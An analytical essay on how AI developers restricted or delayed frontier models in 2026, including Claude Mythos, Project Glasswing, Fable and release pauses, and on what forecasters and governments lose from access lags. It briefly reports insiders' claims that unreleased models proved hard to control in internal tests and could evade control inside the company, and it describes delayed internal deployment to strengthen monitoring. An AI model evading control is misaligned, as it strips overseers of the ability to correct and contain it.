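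Anthropic's chief science officer defended the Windsurf decision by saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". That is a reasonable answer about a direct rival, but Anthropic's commercial terms go further and forbid customers to build any "competing product or service". The clause could cover more customers as Anthropic adds legal, financial and design tools. A Google spokesperson gave VentureBeat a narrower defense of the company's February ban, saying that Google was enforcing its terms of service and did not intend to bar people permanently from using Antigravity with other platforms.

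The bans on third-party tools are better evidence than the usage caps that developers favor their own products. The caps also apply to those products, including Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity, whereas the bans keep the flat fee for the developer's tool and make people pay extra to use a competitor's. But a subscriber who switches from OpenClaw to Claude Code still uses Anthropic's serving chips, so the ban frees compute for research only if people use the model less after switching.

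## Strong models held back from release

In April 2026 Anthropic went further than rationing and kept its best model off general sale. By the end of November it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It gave safety as the reason both times, and the evidence mostly supports that. But Anthropic's staff used the April model for AI research while it was off general sale, as they would have if the company had held it back to save chips.

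### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. It is a general-purpose model, but its skill with code makes it very good at finding security flaws. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". An attacker who learns of a flaw before the software's maker does can exploit it until users install a patch. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had models this capable.

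The selected organisations joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including the three big cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, also took part. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

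On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company chose new partners that each maintain code attackers could use to do catastrophic damage. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Forecasters and policy institutes would not have qualified, even if they were willing to pay.

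Anthropic's partners included Google, which trains rival models, though Google got access for defensive security work. This is evidence that Anthropic wasn't mainly guarding a secret from competitors.

Anthropic seems to have restricted the model voluntarily. In *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), hugobowne writes that the company's own scaling policy did not require the restriction. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz could think of only one earlier model that its developer had at first kept from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. The comparison covers only models that developers announced.

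OpenAI limited a cybersecurity model to selected users in the same month. The timing is consistent with both companies fearing AI-assisted hacking, but both were also short of chips that spring. OpenAI has since built another cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that it scored 61% on a cyberattack benchmark, compared with 76.3% for Anthropic's newest restricted model, but the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so the scores aren't a fair comparison.

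### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. On 9 June it released an updated model in two forms. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards that blocked or weakened its answers in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including Apple, according to MacRumors.

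Only a week before the release, Anthropic had written in its announcement of the Glasswing expansion that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI companies, wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and pushed the model out the door. He also noted that the company's valuation had jumped after the original warnings.

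A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic settled for strong but imprecise safeguards. In June the company admitted favouring broad coverage over precision to launch sooner. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards substantially reduced the number of harmless requests they blocked. Marcus also treats Fable and Mythos as the same product, but Anthropic still sells the version with fewer safeguards only to vetted customers.

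The US government then used export controls to cut off access to both models in mid-June. When it relented, Anthropic announced it had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations". Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries by then, so the foreign partners seem to have waited longer for access.

By December 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, through verification programmes instead of waiting for an invitation. Everyone else could buy Fable 5.2, which performs almost as well for ordinary work. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

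### Signs that chips mattered

Glasswing partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. That was five times the price of Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's newest public models in early June, as listed in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each cost $10 for input and $50 for output, and Mythos 5.2 now costs $8 and $40. If serving costs fell roughly in line with prices, models of this class became much cheaper to serve within months. A company short of chips would have had good reason to wait for a cheaper version before opening the model to everyone.

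Anthropic was short of chips. It announced Mythos Preview three days after it barred third-party agent tools from its subscriptions, and released Fable 5 about a month after the Colossus 1 deal eased the shortage.

Serving the Glasswing partners took little capacity by comparison. Their $100 million in credits, if fully used, would have equaled about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. So the restriction probably saved a lot of serving compute, whatever the motive.

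I would still expect a company that was mainly saving chips to have behaved differently.

The developer released Fable 5 while it was still too short of capacity to keep the model in its subscriptions, so the shortage alone wasn't enough to hold the model back. It has kept restricting Mythos 5 and its successors, although a request to Mythos should need about as many chips as the same request to Fable. Mythos and Fable differ only in their safeguards, so safety better explains the restriction. The chip shortage probably affected when the public got Fable and on what terms.

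### The four-month hold

Dario Amodei wrote that by delaying the release of Mythos, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He was replying on X on 21 October 2026 to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

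According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic made an early version of the model available for internal use on 24 February, after a review of its alignment.

| Who got a Mythos-class model | When (2026) | Access lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February | None |
| About 50 Glasswing partners | 7 April | 42 days |
| About 150 more organisations | From 2 June | At least 98 days |
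| Any paying customer, with safeguards (Fable 5) | 9 June | 105 days |
| The general public, without those safeguards | Not by early December | Over nine months |

The "four months" lag was about three and a half months, and safety concerns don't explain all of it. The February model was an early version, and every developer tests and adjusts a model before selling it. By 7 April, Anthropic was ready to serve Mythos Preview to partners through its own API and three cloud platforms. If it had sold the model to everyone that day, the lag would have been 42 days, so by this estimate the restriction added about nine weeks.

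Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had reason to make the decision sound like a sacrifice. But the lead does seem to have been short. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether access lags are growing. Developers announce release dates but rarely the day their staff first used a model, so the lag can't be calculated for most models released in 2025 or 2026. The 105 days for Mythos is well short of the six months OpenAI reported spending on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023.

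### What employees told Axios

Some people inside the companies want much longer holds. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

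The sources described three options, which would affect outsiders in quite different ways:

- The companies could keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders would get nothing new, while the developers' own research could continue with ever better models.
- They could sell narrower products for fields such as science, mathematics and business. Customers would get some of the benefit, but they couldn't put their own questions to the underlying model or find out what else it can do.
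- They could stop training new models. Outsiders would then fall no further behind, and would catch up if the companies later released what they already had.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The objection to the first option is fair, because filters on a public product can stop customers from misusing a model but can't stop the model from evading control inside the company.

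The report's sources are anonymous, which limits how far readers can rely on it. Readers can't tell what jobs the sources hold, or whether they want to influence the debate they describe. Some of them work outside both companies. "Many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and employees who are content with the release plans have less reason to talk to a reporter.

Public evidence supports parts of the story, though. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the company was using at least one stronger model internally before outsiders could buy access to it.

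More support came six days later, when Amodei published an essay on slowing the development of AI. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's disclosure that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, after finding that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

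Amodei's account only partly matches the sources. He attributed the paused launches to the risk that customers would misuse the models, while the sources' main concern was losing control of the models. The delay to internal deployment is closer to that concern.

Johnson's headline also conflates the release pause with a separate decision to delay pretraining. The six weeks refer to the pretraining delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The release pause has no published end date and lasts until Anthropic decides that the classifiers are good enough.

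Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. One morning's trading doesn't show what investors were reacting to, but it suggests that a company can announce a delay without its share price falling.

### Research during a safety hold

People who need a model now are stuck without it whatever the developer's reason for withholding it, but the reason affects who might be given access later. A developer that withholds a model for safety can still admit people it trusts, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, while one that is trying to save chips has a reason to refuse even trustworthy users if they would use the model heavily.

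Holding a model back for safety can also move compute to research without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer has set aside 30 units of compute to launch a model, then postpones the launch for nine weeks to improve its filters. It could use that compute to loosen the usage limits on its older models, or leave the chips idle. Otherwise, the compute goes to research for those nine weeks. An outsider who saw only the delay and the growth in research compute might easily conclude that the developer had withheld the model to free the chips.

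The bigger advantage is probably the model itself. Anthropic wrote in the system card, quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, that its staff had come to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less supervision than earlier models had. In March 2026, when the model was not generally available outside the company, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

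The company also runs a standard test in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Neither result measures what Anthropic gained from having the model to itself, because other researchers also had AI. They could use the best public models, and rival developers had their own unreleased ones. Suppose the best public model would have tripled a researcher's output and Mythos Preview quadrupled it. Exclusive use would then have made Anthropic's staff a third more productive than people with the public model. Over 105 days they would have done 140 days' worth of work, a gain of five weeks. Actual progress would have been slower, since much of research is waiting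 for experiments.

This complicates Amodei's claim about the lost lead. Anthropic gave up sales, and its rivals had time to catch up with the product it might have been selling, but it could still use the model in its own research. A developer that holds a model back for safety can therefore get ahead in research even as it falls behind commercially.

A developer can avoid gaining that advantage only by limiting its own use as well. The November measures partly did this. Besides delaying one model's internal deployment, Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, according to Nolan. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones.

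The six-week pretraining delay may matter less than it sounds. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Even a sincere pause leaves other research running. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. In the same model, keeping up the 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The estimates are very uncertain, but it makes sense that the wait would have the larger effect, because only the wait restricts the use of new models in research.

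### What AI researchers expected

In 2025, well before Mythos, Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether companies would release models capable of research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release.

The interviewers found seven of their 25 participants through papers they had written on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. Seven participants worked at frontier developers, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. One researcher identified the recurring arguments in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the participants by what they expected.

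One participant argued that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries, a return of ten to one. Of the reasons to keep models internal, this is the closest to the compute motive. Anthropic's customers paid at least $5.46 per dollar of serving compute in the first half of 2026, so if both figures held for the next chip, using it for research would return more than using it to serve customers. But both figures are averages at best, and the participant's was a guess.

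The most common reason for expecting public release was money, which came up in ten transcripts. A start-up founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Government intervention came up in seven transcripts. One participant predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself. Others mentioned leaks by insiders and the companies' habit of boasting about their models' abilities.

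A sample like this can show which arguments informed people find plausible, and that they disagree, but not what share of AI researchers hold each view. Even if the 20 people had been chosen at random, ten out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%. They were not chosen at random, and many had already written or thought about self-improving AI. If Claude misread two transcripts, the headline figure could be off by ten percentage points.

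The paper's abstract gives a higher count, with 17 of 25 participants expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. That is a looser prediction than saying that companies will not release them. Participants also generally used "internal" to mean closed to the public and commercial customers, but not necessarily to government agencies.

The interviewers defined the models broadly, as systems that could contribute meaningfully to developing frontier AI. By that definition, the majority view has not come true so far. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, and the company released Fable 5 for general sale a month later. But it restricted customers' use of Fable to develop frontier AI, which was the use the interviews were about, while its own researchers kept using the company's models for that purpose.

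## What forecasters, policy analysts and governments would lose

In 2026, the public waited 105 days for a Mythos-class model, and the delay hardly affected some people. An official who wants to know how other countries have cut hospital waiting times can get most of the answer from last year's model. But a researcher estimating what AI will be able to do next year needs the newest model, because it is the best available evidence.

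### What outsiders use the models for

The best-documented government use is finding evidence. Nesta, a British charity that works on public policy, built an AI tool called Policy Atlas that searches for studies and for examples of what other countries have tried. Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, reports that 40 people at the UK's health department and ten at the Cabinet Office have tried it, many on live policy questions. Serving so few people doesn't take much compute. One research officer said the tool saved a lot of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. Another user preferred its summaries to those from research agents on general-purpose AI platforms. That is one person's opinion, but it suggests that a well-designed search matters more for this work than the newest model.

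Other government use is harder to trace. Germany, Switzerland and the UK keep public registers of some of the AI tools they have built or bought, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, but these registers don't capture officials' informal use of chatbots. A Cabinet Office foresight lead, writing in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, mentioned a news story about a UK minister using AI for policy advice and guessed that senior leaders worldwide were experimenting too. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI output. Without central records of where it uses AI, the ministry can't work out what it would lose if developers withdrew access.

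Forecasters use the models much more heavily. A forecasting bot is usually a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a scaffold, a program that makes the model search the news, break the question into parts and combine several attempts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one company's bot whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The bot took five minutes and cost $8, and its estimate was 7%. A human superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on such questions, estimated 5–10%.

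At that price, a charity can check dozens of ideas that would never have justified hiring a team of experts. This kind of work depends more on high volume than on having the latest model. Bot makers who compete in forecasting tournaments need both. People who study AI itself, such as the evaluators at METR and the analysts at Epoch AI, need the newest model most.

### What a lag costs in accuracy

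The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, outsiders four months behind would be using models that score about 5 points below the best.

Two forecasting benchmarks can be used to estimate how much accuracy the same lag would lose. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions, so lower is better. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report scores of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later. The forecasting website Metaculus uses its own scale, on which higher is better. *AI forecasting in 2026*,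 a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, estimates that frontier models gain about 0.9 points a month on that scale.

| Access lag | ECI points lost | Increase in Brier score | Metaculus points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days (Glasswing partners) | 1.6 | 0.002 | 1.2 |
| 105 days (public, Fable 5) | 4.0 | 0.004 | 3.1 |
| Four months | 4.7 | 0.005 | 3.6 |
| One year | 14 | 0.015 | 10.8 |

The Brier losses are tiny for a single question. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens scores 0.09. Scoring 0.005 better would have required a forecast of 70.8%, and scoring 0.015 better would have required 72.6%. No minister would decide differently because of that. But the loss from a year's lag is nearly as large as the 0.017 gap that Bastani and colleagues found between the best models and superforecasters in early 2026, so it is worth avoiding over hundreds of questions.

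Metaculus tournaments suggest a bigger loss. A team of the ten best bots answers the same questions as ten professional forecasters. On a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the professionals'. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in early 2026. If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 69%. Anyone limited to 2025 models would probably have missed much of that improvement.

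Outsiders wouldn't have missed all of the improvement, because scaffolds also got better. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that ran OpenAI's o3 with a single prompt came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best simple bot came only 18th out of 173. Outsiders who lost the newest model could keep their scaffolds, although these may help older models less.

The newest results suggest that a short lag now makes little difference on questions like these. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the bot team at −0.26 and finds no significant change since the spring. Bots may be approaching the limit of what anyone can predict about such events, or the professionals may be improving too. Human forecasters also use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If developers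 withdrew access, human forecasters could get worse along with the bots.

The table also assumes smooth progress, but real progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1 (17 December 2024) at 142.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 March 2025) at 144.6, and o3 (16 April 2025) at 147.1. Someone who still had only o1 would have been 1.9 points behind after 104 days and 4.4 points behind 16 days later.

With a constant lag, the loss stays the same from year to year because outsiders keep getting better models. If a developer stops releasing new models altogether, the loss grows by about 14 ECI points a year for as long as the trend continues and nobody else sells equally good models.

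### Would an older or open-weight model do?

Outsiders could plausibly manage with an older model, a good search tool and several attempts at each question. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat an unscaffolded version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* equates this lead to about nine months of model progress. It also reports a live test in which removing search made a bot's Brier score 3.6 times as high (lower is better).

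Where a prediction market exists, its price may improve forecasts as much as a new model would. One of the best systems on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi, checks its answer against the market price and reconsiders if they differ. This improves its Brier score by nearly 0.01, about as much as eight months of progress on the benchmark. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 reliably beat the market price they had been given. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, finds that models added almost no information beyond a liquid market's price in 2024 and no more in 2026. Vaticinus has a commercial interest in how people measure forecasts, so its result deserves some caution, but it agrees with Dominus's.

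Similarly, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no statistically significant differences between seven models in forecasting 104 football matches. The best model was about as accurate as the bookmakers. Someone who lost access to it could have used another of the seven.

Most policy questions have no liquid betting market. There is none, for example, on whether a change to disability benefits will raise employment in Wales. Analysts working on such questions have no market price to copy, so they depend more on the model. Benchmarks are also least informative for these questions, because they use questions that have a clear answer within months.

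Better search hasn't closed the gap for weaker models either. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, with 11 different search setups. The best setup averaged 3.47 points per question, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 11.32 with the same prompt. A newer open-weight model, DeepSeek 3.2, averaged 7.22, and its confidence interval overlaps with GPT-5.1's. People with the newest models can use good search too. The ten best bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey all used GPT-5.2 or a newer model.

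Combining forecasts helps mainly when they are good and their errors differ. The seven football models' forecasts were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.943, so averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over a typical model. Including weak bots makes the combined forecast worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best.

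How far behind the open-weight models are depends on who is measuring.

| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| ECI, average since January 2026 | Four months, or 8 points |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | Six to seven months |
| Cyber skills, UK AI Security Institute | Four to seven months |
| Assembling furniture from photos | About seven months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Roughly four to six months |
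| Eight private benchmarks | Roughly eight to ten months |

The ECI figures come from Epoch AI, which compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the long-run rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the average lag of four months understates the gap. The cyber and furniture results appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the British estimate in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The last two rows are from an older analysis, *How far behind are open models?* Open models did worse on the private benchmarks, whose questions nobody can train on. Nobody can train on a policy analyst's private questions either, so the longer lag may be the better guide.

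Extra training can make up some of the difference. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on forecasting questions and found that it matched Gemini 3 Pro. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* calls the trained model experimental, and the test used questions whose answers were already known. Few nonprofits could do the training themselves.

An open-weight model also gets worse as its training data goes out of date. On the Daily Oracle benchmark, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years, and search reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Outsiders would need a steady supply of new open-weight models, which isn't guaranteed, especially if the makers of those models rely on distilling the closed models that developers would be withholding.

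The substitutes are probably enough for finding evidence and for questions with a good market price. Relying on them for hard questions without a good market price might set an analyst back by about half a year.

### Too few runs

Usage caps and high prices can hurt forecasters more than delayed access to new models. Metaculus tested eight models, each in a standard version and one that reasons for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight cases. GPT-5.1 scored 11.32 with high reasoning effort and 4.56 without it. The older o3 scored 8.46, so a forecaster who could afford only standard GPT-5.1 might have done better with o3, though the confidence intervals overlap.

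Good bots also query a model many times per question. Winners in autumn 2025 made about 28 model calls per question, compared with about seven for the rest. The 15 best spent around $1.40 per question. Several bot makers said they regretted trying to save money by making fewer forecasts per question.

Policy work can need far more runs than a tournament. Ministers usually want to know whether a particular policy will raise unemployment, which requires separating the policy's effect from everything else that might affect jobs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes one approach, in which a bot forecasts every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which would cost $8,192 at $8 each. A think tank could pay that for an important question. If the price rose fivefold, the cost would be about $41,000. With a cap of 50 runs a day,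 the work would take three weeks.

Nobody yet knows how well this works. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing causal forecasts on a computer strategy game, where researchers can replay history with one thing changed. Part of what outsiders would lose, then, is the chance to develop the method.

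Human experts can replace AI on a few important questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, a weakness the institute itself lists. Either way, a ministry with one big question could hire people and get an answer about as good as an AI system's. It would wait weeks and pay thousands of dollars, and it couldn't do that for a thousand questions.

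The shortage may also get worse even if no developer withdraws access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If prices rose as a result, a nonprofit on a fixed budget would be among the first to be priced out.

### Losing a model already in use

When a developer withdraws a model, its users also lose the benefit of what they had learned about it. For example, a forecasting team may know that its bot is overconfident about elections and correct for this, but the same correction may be wrong for the replacement.

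Checking the replacement model takes time because the events it forecasts have to happen first. ForecastBench doesn't rank a system on its main leaderboard until 50 days after the system's first forecasts. An early ranking takes about ten days, but it covers only questions generated automatically from data such as economic statistics. An analyst who lost access to a model on 1 March would be relying on a poorly tested replacement until late April.

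A replacement model that is as good on average can still be worse on an analyst's subject. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compares four recent models by topic. Claude Opus 4.7's forecasting loss, a measure of error, was 10% higher than GPT-5.5's on climate questions and 37% higher on commodities. Losing GPT-5.5 would therefore matter much more to someone who forecasts food prices than to someone who forecasts temperatures.

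Withdrawal would do the most harm to estimates published at regular intervals. If a department publishes a monthly estimate of drought risk and the figure jumps in the month it changes models, readers can't tell whether the risk went up. The usual remedy is to run both models side by side for a few months, which is only possible if the developer gives notice. Nobody got notice when US export controls cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. A delay in releasing new models doesn't cause this problem, because nobody outside the developer has built anything on a model that hasn't gone on sale. Open-weight models also avoid it, because a department can keep its copy.

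### Misjudging AI progress

Outsiders judge how fast AI is improving mainly from the models they can use. If they know those models are four months behind the developers' internal ones, they can allow for it, but a change in the lag is much more misleading.

If the lag between developers first using a model internally and releasing it grew from three months to nine over a year, outsiders would see only six months' worth of progress in that year. If the best internal model improved by 14 ECI points over the same year, the best public model would improve by only 7. Outsiders would conclude that AI progress had slowed to half its former speed, when developers were actually keeping more of it to themselves.

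Forecasters already tend to underestimate AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. In November, an unreleased version of Claude was used to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody who had watched that model work would presumably have given more than 5%. But forecasters made similar mistakes in earlier years, when delays before release seem to have mattered less, so unreleased models can't fully explain the underestimates.

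Governments base their plans on such judgements. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for the future of AI in July 2026 so that departments could test their policies against each one. A department that mistakenly thought AI was slowing down could easily prepare for the wrong scenario, which would be more harmful than relying on a slightly inaccurate inflation forecast.

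The same lag may also matter more as AI progress accelerates. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from a published model of AI progress. In June 2028, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast and a model three months older makes it about twice as fast, so insiders work 1.4 times as fast as people using the older model. By May 2029, the two multipliers are 1,700 and 84, and insiders work 20 times as fast. According to the post, these numbers probably overstate the gap for outsiders, because AI speeds up their work less than it speeds up software research. The numbers also depend on a forecast of superintelligence within three years. The gap seems likely to grow if progress keeps accelerating, but not if it levels off.

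Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives some evidence that use inside the companies is rising fast. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. An outside researcher on a grant can't match that even with the same model.

### When the company has the better analyst

A frontier developer has an interest in the rules governments write for it, and its policy staff can use models the regulator doesn't have. A company that expects a bill on AI safety could have its best model look for loopholes in each draft, estimate what each clause would cost, and predict which arguments would persuade which committee members. The regulator's analysts would do the same work with an older model, or with none.

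There is no public evidence that any developer has used an unreleased model to lobby. But Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely before outsiders had it, and a policy team would have no obvious reason not to use an unreleased model too.

The difference in the quality of each analysis would probably be small, at least with a lag of a few months, but the difference in quantity might matter more. Kanders found that AI speeds up the search for evidence but not the judgement that follows. A company could submit 400 pages of well-sourced argument overnight, and someone at the regulator would still have to decide whether to believe it. Officials told Nesta that they also wanted AI to help them scrutinise proposals from other departments, and a regulator facing those 400 pages would want the same help.

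The developer's larger advantage is that it knows what its own models can do. If it tells a regulator that a rule is unnecessary because models can't yet do something dangerous, a regulator who has seen only last year's model has no good way to check, even with a better forecasting bot.

### Which users would keep access

The US and UK governments are the least likely to lose access, because both have bodies that test frontier models and developers want the governments' goodwill. *Model access for third-parties* leaves governments out of its main argument for this reason, though it also expresses slight concern about officials having much better models than the public.

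A government that can test a new model can't necessarily use it for other work. A government institute may have the model for a few weeks to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon, but that doesn't let the finance ministry use it to forecast tax receipts. Security programmes such as Project Glasswing are also narrow. A government could therefore have early access while nearly all of its analysts used the same models as everyone else.

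The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the UK government, has urged it to draw up a plan for AI sovereignty (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Without one, the council thinks, the country risks becoming merely a high-value customer of foreign developers. Those developers can still give their own researchers priority over such a customer when they allocate chips.

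The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a powerful government can lose a supplier without any shortage of chips. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence work. In the spring, Metaculus asked forecasters whether the designation would be in force on 1 May, and it was.

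In September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A California court had earlier found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

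This dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with the model and who controlled it, so reserving compute for the government would not have settled it. The court's reasoning also applies to developers other than Anthropic, since any developer can change or switch off a model it hosts. A government that finds this unacceptable needs a copy it can run itself, which for most governments means an open-weight model several months behind the frontier.

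Other governments have less to bargain with because they lack American regulators' power over the companies, and most have no testing institute that developers value. When the US relaxed its export controls on Mythos 5, American organisations got the model back first. The EU is a partial exception. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI says that evaluators should be able to test models with minimal safeguards, according to a comment under *Model access for third-parties*. But that access doesn't give European ministries a better tool for their own analysis.

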